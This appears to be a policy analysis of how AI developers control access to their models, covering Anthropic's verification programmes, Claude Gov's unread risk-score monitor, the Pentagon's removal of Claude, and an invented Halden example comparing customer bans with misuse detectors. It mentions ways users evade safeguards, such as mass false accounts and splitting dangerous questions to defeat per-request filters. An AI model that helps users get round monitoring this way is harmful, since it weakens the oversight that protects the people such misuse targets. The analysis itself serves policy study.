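For their riskiest capabilities, developers can use vetted access, which requires customers to show that their use is legitimate. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works roughly this way. The company's usage policy already lets people look for weaknesses in a computer system if they own it, or if its owner has authorised the work and the law allows it. If a hospital hires a security tester to try to break into its network, the work complies with the policy. Claude's real-time safeguards may still block it, because an attacker would make the same request and the request alone doesn't prove that the hospital authorised the work. The tester can apply to the programme and, if accepted, use Claude with adjusted safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for biology.

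These programmes reduce the number of legitimate users the safeguards block by mistake. Unlike tailored exceptions, they don't permit anything the usage policy forbids.

However, security work depends most on whether the system's owner has agreed to it, and the applicant's identity is only indirect evidence of that. A dishonest tester at an honest firm could use the looser safeguards against a system whose owner never agreed. Anthropic can still monitor the account, but it would be relying on the same signals as before.

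The policy makes access subject to "program-specific eligibility criteria" and does not mention an appeal in the passage that introduces the programmes. That leaves a rejected applicant in a weaker position than a federal agency that OpenAI suspends, which can use the government's contract-disputes procedure. The agency has lost a service it had already bought, which is not usually true of a rejected applicant.

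Project Glasswing is much more selective. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, as a way to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity before offering any similar model to the public. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model. Anthropic later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers.

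In June, Anthropic split its next generation of models into two products. The public got Fable 5, while a small number of trusted organisations got Mythos 5. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5 as a version of Fable without the strict safeguards on biology and cyberattacks. Two customers asking the same question could therefore face different safeguards, depending on who they were.

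A short list of approved customers is easier to check and less likely to leak, but it leaves out most of the people who have software to defend. A regional water company may need help finding its weaknesses more than a large bank does, but the bank has a security department that can vouch for its staff, and the developer has probably already heard of the bank. The case for a short list also weakens over time, because attackers will eventually get similarly capable models elsewhere. OpenAI faces the same trade-off in its trusted access programme for cyber defenders.

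A customer's purpose is hardest to check when the customer is a state. The NSA, reportedly an early user of Mythos, both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and it looks for the same flaws in either case. Whether the work is defensive depends on whether the agency reports a flaw to the software's maker or keeps it secret, and the AI company may never find out which it did.

### Resellers and contractors

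A cloud company can usually identify a customer more easily than the developer can, because it sends the bills. The developer can ask for some of that information, as Anthropic does with the form that AWS customers fill in before they first use Claude. But neither company learns much about what a customer is doing just from knowing who it is. Microsoft, for example, had a large contract with Israel's defence ministry but learned from a newspaper what Unit 8200 was reportedly storing.

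Contractors add another layer between the developer and the user. The district court notes that defence contractors sell the government some products that contain Claude and others that they only used Claude to build. Software in the second group may contain no model for the developer to monitor or switch off.

The best-known product in the first group is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. In an interview reported by Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. He denied that AI picks the targets. A developer whose model is one component of such a system can't check for itself whether that is true. It would have to ask Palantir or the Pentagon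 whether the model had summarised the reports, sorted the list or done neither.

If the developer didn't like the answer, its main remedy would be to stop supplying the contractor. That could also cut off clients who had done nothing wrong, unless the contract let the developer exclude individual clients.

### What Anthropic could see at the Pentagon

The strongest evidence about isolated networks is in the district court's August 2026 ruling. The court found it undisputed that the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were "purely contractual", that Anthropic was "incapable of enforcing" them technologically, and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

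This finding rests on a sworn statement from Anthropic's side, and it supported Anthropic's argument that it couldn't sabotage a military operation. But the government had good reason to contest it, since Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. If the government had had evidence of a hidden way in, it would surely have produced it.

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave in certain ways, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests as they arrive, and binding customers to the usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only some of these protections. Instead of the blocking safeguards, it has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and records it. The monitor cannot intervene or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Presumably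 the Pentagon or the companies that host the model for it can, though the court doesn't identify who reads them.

Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to combine phone locations with a voter list to name everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. The monitor might give the prompt a high score, but the score would be logged on a system that Anthropic can't reach. Claude would answer or refuse according to its training. If it answered, the analyst would have broken the contract's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic would find out only if someone with access to the log or the analyst told it. A log like this doesn't help the supplier enforce its own terms, though it could still be useful to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

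Anthropic lacks control except through training, which the D.C. Circuit gave much more weight than the district court did. The majority wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", such as one against making biological or nuclear weapons, and that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The district court discussed only one such episode, in which the commercial model refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

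The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A supplier can build refusals into a model before delivering it, and they work on any network without anyone monitoring its use. This works better for some limits than for others. A request for a nerve agent recipe is suspicious whoever sends it, but mass surveillance can consist of many routine requests to merge tables, and the model may have no way to detect that the data describes Americans. The court that found Anthropic unable to enforce its limits was discussing this second kind of limit.

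Anthropic also can't update a model it has handed over the way it could update ordinary software. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model to replace the old one. If Anthropic had discovered a breach and ended the contract, the copy already on the network would have kept working for as long as the Pentagon chose to run it.

The word "direct" in the court's finding matters because a supplier can still learn things indirectly. Government customers gave Anthropic feedback on Claude's performance, all of it positive outside the argument over the limits. Suppliers can also learn from conversations. Michael counted the Anthropic executive's remark against the company, though it was apparently a question about how the military had used Claude. Asking is one of the few checks available to a company that can't see the work, but after Michael's reaction, other suppliers may conclude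 that it is safer not to ask.

The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. Anthropic had no comparable information about the Pentagon when it decided whether to trust it with Claude.

### The removal of Claude

President Trump's order of February 27, 2026 went to every federal agency at the same time, so it shows how much the way an agency gets access to AI affects how quickly that access ends.

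Civilian agencies that used Claude through shared services or ordinary subscriptions dropped it within days. The government's purchasing agency suspended all Anthropic models on its platform immediately, and the personnel office blocked access the same day. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude on March 3, and the Treasury no longer had it by the end of that week. Administrators could do much of this by closing accounts or, at the Department of Homeland Security, by blocking Anthropic's tools at the firewall.

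The Pentagon used Claude in that weekend's attack on Iran and was still using it afterwards, according to two sources in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks" and extended the ban to every defence contract. Hegseth had directed Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic's request to suspend the designation pointed out the contradiction in banning other contractors from using a product that the Pentagon was requiring Anthropic to supply.

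Twelve days after the memorandum, the removal had not begun. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Scientific American explains some of the delay. Engineers have to remove each integration separately, and any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. An expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Staff who have learned to spot Claude's mistakes also have to learn to spot another model's, because each model makes different kinds of mistakes.

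Some customers first had to find out where they were using Claude, because without a list they would struggle to prove that they had stopped. The health department told its staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" about products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. If a contractor's programmers had used Claude to write part of a logistics system, for example, it wasn't clear whether the contractor had to rewrite that part.

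By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows. The 180-day deadline was September 1, but on September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. By its own count, the Pentagon missed the deadline even though it wanted to leave, had the president's support, and had repeated offers from Amodei to help with the transition. A supplier trying to withdraw a model from an unwilling military would have had a much harder time.

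Accounts conflict over when Claude left Maven. Vincent reported that Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC, relying on its own sources, reported that Claude was still in the system in the autumn. On October 11, Sankar told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact, and that the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

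Michael and Sankar were both in a position to know, but they also had reasons to say the change had gone smoothly. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, and Sankar was promoting Palantir's software partly on how easily customers could switch models. The BBC's sources had less obvious reasons to mislead, though outsiders can't judge how much of the system those sources could see. Both accounts could be right, because Palantir lets people who build applications choose their model, so it may have moved the main work to other models while Claude remained installed for some users. Anthropic can't readily settle the question either, because it has never been able to see the Pentagon's prompts.

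## Whether rules about customers work better than rules about uses

A firm that can't see how customers use its model can instead choose its customers carefully.

### The case for judging the customer

A customer-based rule lets a firm check a customer's identity once, before granting access, and the firm then doesn't need to read anyone's prompts. The rule also ought to be hard to reinterpret, because there is less room to dispute whether a customer is a police force than whether a use counts as "surveillance".

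The point about prompts is the strongest. If Anthropic had never sold to the Pentagon, it would not have had to worry about a model on a classified network. But a firm can ignore what happens after the sale only if its customers don't share the model or its answers. Microsoft supplies ICE through partners, and OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA seems to cover use by the agency but not work that an army command does for it. To apply a customer-based rule in such cases, the firm has to monitor how customers use the model to find out where the answers go.

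Checking a customer once is rarely enough. According to Anthropic, three Chinese developers used about 24,000 false accounts to get around its exclusion of Chinese companies. An honest customer's ownership can also change, so an ownership rule needs repeated checks. A company that is 49% Chinese-owned when it signs up may be 51% Chinese-owned a year later.

Rules about customers get reinterpreted, but mostly in borderline cases. It is unclear whether Amazon's moratorium on "police" covers the FBI, and Microsoft's limit on facial recognition briefly became a ban on police departments because four words were missing. Still, nobody has argued that a city police force falls outside either rule. Rules about uses can be read in ways that leave out cases close to the ones they were written for. For example, OpenAI's ban on deliberately tracking Americans may not cover an analyst who collects thousands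 of Americans' movements while tracking one foreigner.

The main objection to customer-based rules is that they block harmless work, such as a police force's meeting minutes or a Chinese-owned studio's children's games. They also don't cover the same harm when another customer causes it. The rules are unfair to a company that has done nothing wrong and has no finding to appeal. Unfairness to a police department matters less, but a crime victim may wait longer because the detective can't use a model to translate an interview.

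### Halden's 100,000 accounts

How much these objections matter depends on numbers that no AI company publishes, so the ones here are invented. Suppose Halden, the imaginary firm whose model compares faces, has 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to police forces. Halden wants to stop customers from secretly identifying strangers by their faces. Five percent of the police accounts try to do this, as do 0.1% of the others, which makes 50 police accounts and 99 others. A police account is 50 times as likely to try it, but other customers hold about two-thirds of the accounts that try, because there are far more of them.

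Halden first bans the police. Its checks recognise 80% of police accounts, so it closes 800 of them. If the offenders' accounts are as easy to recognise as other police accounts, the ban stops 40 of the 149 attempts and shuts out 760 harmless accounts.

Halden then drops the ban and tries a detector, which catches 70% of the forbidden uses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless accounts. The detector stops about 104 attempts and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If half the police accounts run on systems that Halden can't see, the detector stops about 87 attempts.

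On these figures the detector does much better, even with half the police hidden from it. The ban blocks 19 harmless accounts for each attempt it stops, while the detector raises about ten false alarms for each attempt it stops. A false alarm may also take a reviewer only a few minutes to check. But if Halden automatically suspends every flagged account, it will shut out more harmless customers in total than the ban did.

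The table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Attempts | Police ban stops | Detector stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, all accounts visible | 149 | 40 | 104 |
| Half the police accounts out of sight | 149 | 40 | 87 |
| All the police accounts out of sight | 149 | 40 | 69 |
| Detector catches only 25% | 149 | 40 | 37 |
| Police offenders hide, and the ban finds only 40% of them | 149 | 20 | 104 |
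| 20% of police accounts offend, half the police accounts out of sight | 299 | 160 | 139 |
| Only police offend, all accounts visible | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Only police offend, half the police accounts out of sight | 50 | 40 | 18 |

Banning the police as customers works better than banning a use when hardly anyone else would attempt that use. Recommending whom to arrest is a fair example. If the company can see every account, banning the police stops more attempts only if seven or fewer other customers try the same thing. If it can't see half of the police accounts, the limit rises to 32 other customers. Covert face matching is a poor candidate for a ban on the police, because shops, stalkers and private detectives want it too.

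The ban also works better if the detector misses enough attempts. In the original example, this happens when the detector catches fewer than about 27% of them. Its detection rate could easily be that low for surveillance that consists of routine requests to merge tables.

Counting attempts treats them all as equally harmful, which someone who accepts the argument from power will reject. If an attempt by the police does more harm than one by a shop, the ban looks better. When the firm can see everything, a police attempt has to be about 14 times as harmful as a shop's before the ban prevents more harm, but about three times is enough when the firm can't see half the police accounts. A false match by the police could well be three times as bad as one by a shop, so the choice of rule depends heavily on how much the firm can see.

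The ban's figure of 40 is generous because it assumes that offenders don't hide who they are. A force that plans to break the rules has more reason than others to sign up under a contractor's name. If Halden recognises 80% of police accounts overall but only 40% of the offenders, it stops 20 attempts and shuts out 780 harmless accounts.

The detector's 1% error rate is generous because it applies to whole accounts, while real detectors check individual requests. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, and each account sends 1,000 requests a month, it will wrongly flag almost 10% of the harmless accounts every month, or about 9,500. Halden would need many reviewers or a less sensitive detector.

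### What export inspectors find

Governments have applied both kinds of rule to exports for decades. US law restricts the export of sensitive goods to prohibited users and for prohibited uses. To enforce it, officials carry out "end-use checks", in which they visit the foreign buyer and look for the goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 of these checks in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of them before shipment. The bureau also reviews about 30,500 licence applications a year, so it does look at customers beforehand, but mostly on paper. Even with the law behind them, officials don't rely on a single identity check at the start.

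The checks are often inconclusive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Inspectors passed 544, found signs of a violation in 38 and couldn't complete 94. These figures don't show how common violations are, because staff choose shipments that look risky and the bureau checks less than 1% of exports.

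The bureau keeps a public list of foreign buyers it can't verify, who then face extra restrictions. But only eight of the 94 incomplete checks led to a listing. In one case, a company that was supposed to be in Hong Kong had no premises there and didn't respond to the request for a check. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody followed up, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

The State Department checks arms exports through a separate programme called Blue Lantern. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the programme closed more than 350 cases in the 2025 fiscal year and that 27% of them went against the buyer. The share was more than a third the year before, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The firm calls the drop an improvement, though the share could also have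 fallen because officials chose different cases to check. Cases most often went against buyers because they refused to cooperate.

Intermediaries are as much a problem for export officials as for AI companies. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charge is true, the buyers named on the paperwork presumably looked acceptable but were standing in for a customer that export officials would have refused.

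Limits on use have a weak record too when the customer is a government. Countries that receive American weapons promise to use them only for agreed purposes, keep them secure and not pass them on without permission. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined how the United States enforces those promises. The Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations in February 2025, but the State Department had reported only three to Congress since 2019. One case concerned the alleged transfer of a US military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, and an official responsible for the case couldn't remember it.

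The monitoring behind these figures is much better at finding missing weapons than misused ones. Inspectors count missiles by serial number and check the seals on their containers. GAO had already found in 2022 that the Pentagon's monitoring wasn't designed to detect misuse. At least 12 of the possible violations came to light through news reports or social media, which is also how Microsoft learned about Unit 8200. In another case, officials decided that a country hadn't misused an aircraft because the agreement didn't clearly define the aircraft's permitted uses.

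These comparisons hold best for a model on an isolated network, which the seller hands over much as it would a missile. Even then, software is harder to inspect. An inspector can take an unbroken seal as good evidence that nobody has fired the missile, but can't tell how a model has been used by finding it on the right server. The comparisons are too pessimistic for a model in the seller's own cloud. The seller processes every request there, so it can check far more than 1% of them and cut off a customer without a site visit.

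### What banks learn about their customers

Banks have to do both jobs as well. They must identify customers before opening an account and then watch for suspicious transactions.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, tested whether banks treat riskier customers differently. They set up shell companies, which exist mostly on paper, and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies looked innocuous, while others suggested corruption, tax evasion or terrorist financing. Across thousands of emails, the banks barely distinguished between them. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, so greed doesn't explain the result very well. The researchers think banks may simply follow habits and scripts.

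ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that when customers posed a high risk of secrecy or terrorism, banks tended to accept or refuse them outright instead of looking into their backgrounds. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that these had to identify the company's real owner. BYU's *No ID needed* reports that in an older experiment, nearly half of the firms that set up shell companies for clients didn't collect the identification the law required.

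A bank that sends a friendly reply to an email may still look harder before it opens an account or lets anyone move money. But banks have a legal duty to make these checks and can face large fines if they don't. An AI company applying its own ownership rule has no such duty and usually lacks the staff. An 80% success rate in recognising police accounts may therefore be optimistic for customers who don't want to be recognised.

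Monitoring fails in a different way, by producing many false alarms. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, estimates that 70% to 95% of banks' alerts are false. Halden's detector is within that range, with about 91% of its flags wrong. Only 2% to 10% of bank alerts become reports to the authorities, and police find fewer than a tenth of those reports immediately useful, so a thousand alerts produce fewer than ten such reports.

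Suspicious activity reports seem to be more useful as records to consult later than as tips that start investigations. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, received 4.8 million of them in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened that year began with a filing under the bank secrecy laws, but in 88.6% of all those it opened, the main suspect appeared in at least one such filing. An AI company's logs could be useful in the same way after a scandal, even if nobody noticed the misuse at the time.

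The comparison with banking fails on reporting. A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money tells the government, but an AI company that suspects a police force or a spy agency of misuse would often be reporting the agency to its own government. The company could go to an inspector general, a court or a legislative committee, though it has no established channel like the one banks use. If the work is classified, the company may not be allowed to describe what it saw.

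Redhead also suspects that banks get so many false alarms because they look for criminal patterns within one institution's data. He thinks it is easier to notice when a known customer departs from its usual behaviour. That method needs both halves of the system, because a bank can't tell what is odd for a customer until it knows who the customer is.

### Rules that combine the two

Halden could write a combined rule that forbids police accounts from identifying strangers by face, much as Microsoft does for US city and state police. If it then ran its detector only on the 800 police accounts it recognises, it would catch 28 attempts and raise about eight false alarms. Nearly four in five flags would be right, compared with fewer than one in ten when the detector covers everyone. The same detector makes fewer mistakes for each success here because the offence is more common among these accounts.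 However, Halden would ignore the other 99 offenders, along with any police accounts it didn't recognise.

Halden would do better to forbid the use to everybody and use a customer's identity to decide how closely to look. Suppose it makes the detector more sensitive for the police accounts it recognises, so that it catches 90% of their attempts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Halden would then stop about 112 attempts across all its customers instead of 104. It would also raise about 30 more false alarms, or fewer than four for each extra attempt stopped.

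AI safety researchers have proposed similar arrangements. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an access review with one policy on acceptable uses and another on trustworthy users, in which the developer might screen users' identities and past queries. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, proposes combining identity checks with limits on what a model will do and monitoring of what users ask.

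*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for rules about customers. A developer would sort sensitive answers into categories and give each category only to users with the right credential. For example, a user would need a biosafety certificate to get answers about the surface proteins of viruses. The scheme would also make it harder to split a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones, a tactic that defeats filters that judge each request by its content. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that a basic identity check would cost under $2. Nobody had tested the scheme, and Wybitul calls it a high-level proposal.

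Checking customers' credentials would probably work better for biology than for surveillance. A biosafety certificate is some evidence that its holder handles viruses responsibly. An intelligence agency's credentials prove only that it is an intelligence agency, so the seller still has to decide whether to trust it with a list of protesters.

### Visibility as a condition of sale

A firm could also sell to anyone, provided that it or someone it trusts can monitor the work. This avoids much of the difficulty of recognising customers. Even if Halden doesn't know which accounts belong to the police, it knows which systems it can't monitor, because it had to deliver the model to them.

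In one version of the example, Halden cannot see how half the police accounts, 500 in all, are used. If all of these customers accept monitoring, the detector again stops 104 attempts and Halden loses no customers. If they all refuse, Halden closes their accounts. This stops the 25 attempts they would have made, and the detector catches 87 elsewhere, for a total of about 112. The closures also shut out 475 harmless accounts, compared with 760 under the police ban. Halden therefore does better than with the ban however the police respond, provided that it carries out its threat to close the accounts of those who refuse.

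OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon is the closest real case of a sale made on condition that the seller can check how the product is used. An older precedent is Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for checking the end use of exported arms. A buyer who refuses an inspection gets an unfavourable result, and the department may then deny the export licence. The Commerce Department's Unverified List has a similar purpose, but 94 incomplete checks led to only eight listings, which shows how easily the seller's side can fail to enforce the condition.

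Secrecy is the strongest objection to rules about uses. A spy agency won't let a supplier's staff read its prompts, for good reasons. The contract could instead give the monitoring records to an inspector general with the right clearance. Claude Gov already logs a risk score for each prompt, but the logs still need a reader who doesn't answer to the people writing the prompts. An inspector general could report misuse but not interrupt an operation, which ought to reduce the Pentagon's worry that a supplier could veto one.

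Ordinary customers such as hospitals and law firms also have secrets, and may prefer a seller that promises not to look, as Microsoft does for what customers store in its cloud. A firm that applied the condition to everyone would lose some of its most harmless business. If it applied the condition only to police, armies and spies, it would again have to work out which customers those are.

### Pressure from a powerful customer

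A rule that works on ordinary accounts may still fail when a government wants it removed. Use-based rules have a poor record under that pressure. Google dropped its list of forbidden military uses, OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic kept two limits but lost the customer.

Sellers with far more leverage than an AI company are also lenient with important buyers. GAO examined 12 possible violations by 12 countries that had received American weapons. While those cases were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the same countries. An open investigation doesn't prove that a violation occurred, and GAO didn't choose the 12 cases to be representative. But a Pentagon official told GAO that staff might not report badly stored night vision equipment because they worried about disrupting relations with the country.

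Customer-based rules have mostly excluded customers with little power over the companies, which may be why they seem sturdier than rules about uses. Amazon's and Microsoft's limits on police have lasted for years, but they apply to thousands of separate city forces, none of which is a vital customer. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes companies that the US government already distrusts. OpenAI's and Meta's old bans on military use came closest to excluding a powerful domestic customer, and both companies began allowing US military use in 2024.

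A list of excluded customers is also weaker when the people in charge of it readily grant exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security complains that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, and contrasts this with the 16 new ones the bureau granted in the last three quarters of 2025. The report is openly partisan and compares a whole administration with nine months, but it shows that a company on the list can still get many licences.

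Refusing a whole category of lawful customers can bring political trouble. The OCC (2025), which regulates national banks, reported that the nine largest restricted services between 2020 and 2023 to sectors such as coal, firearms and private prisons, in some cases including immigrant detention centres. One bank cited activities that were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". President Trump issued an executive order against such refusals in August 2025, and the OCC now threatens to refer unlawful ones to the attorney general. The OCC's findings are preliminary, and it wrote them to carry out that order, so they are better evidence of the backlash than of wrongdoing by the banks. In April 2026 regulators adopted a rule that stops them from penalising banks over reputation risk but places no obligations on banks (FDIC, *Agencies Issue Final Rule*, 2026). An AI company that announced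 a ban on ICE would be taking a similar political risk.

Under pressure, a customer-based rule has the advantage of being harder to break unnoticed. When IBM returned to facial recognition for the British Home Office, the contract was public and reporters noticed. Anthropic's exceptions for intelligence agencies drew much less attention when they grew from analysis to some forms of collection, because the customer was the same and only the permitted uses had changed. This advantage disappears if the company sells through a contractor.

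The timing of a refusal may matter more than the kind of rule. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 and from the contest to build drone swarms in 2026, and the government didn't designate it a supply chain risk either time. Anthropic objected very publicly, after the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two companies, they dealt with different officials, and Google was still selling the Pentagon other things. But a customer that has never had the product loses less when a firm refuses, so it has less reason to retaliate. Even then, a government might try to use the Defense Production Act to compel a firm that had never sold it anything.

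A powerful buyer can also use a contract to stop its suppliers from applying either kind of rule, as Israel reportedly did in its Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon. Microsoft, which didn't win that contract, was still free to disable services for Unit 8200 in 2025.
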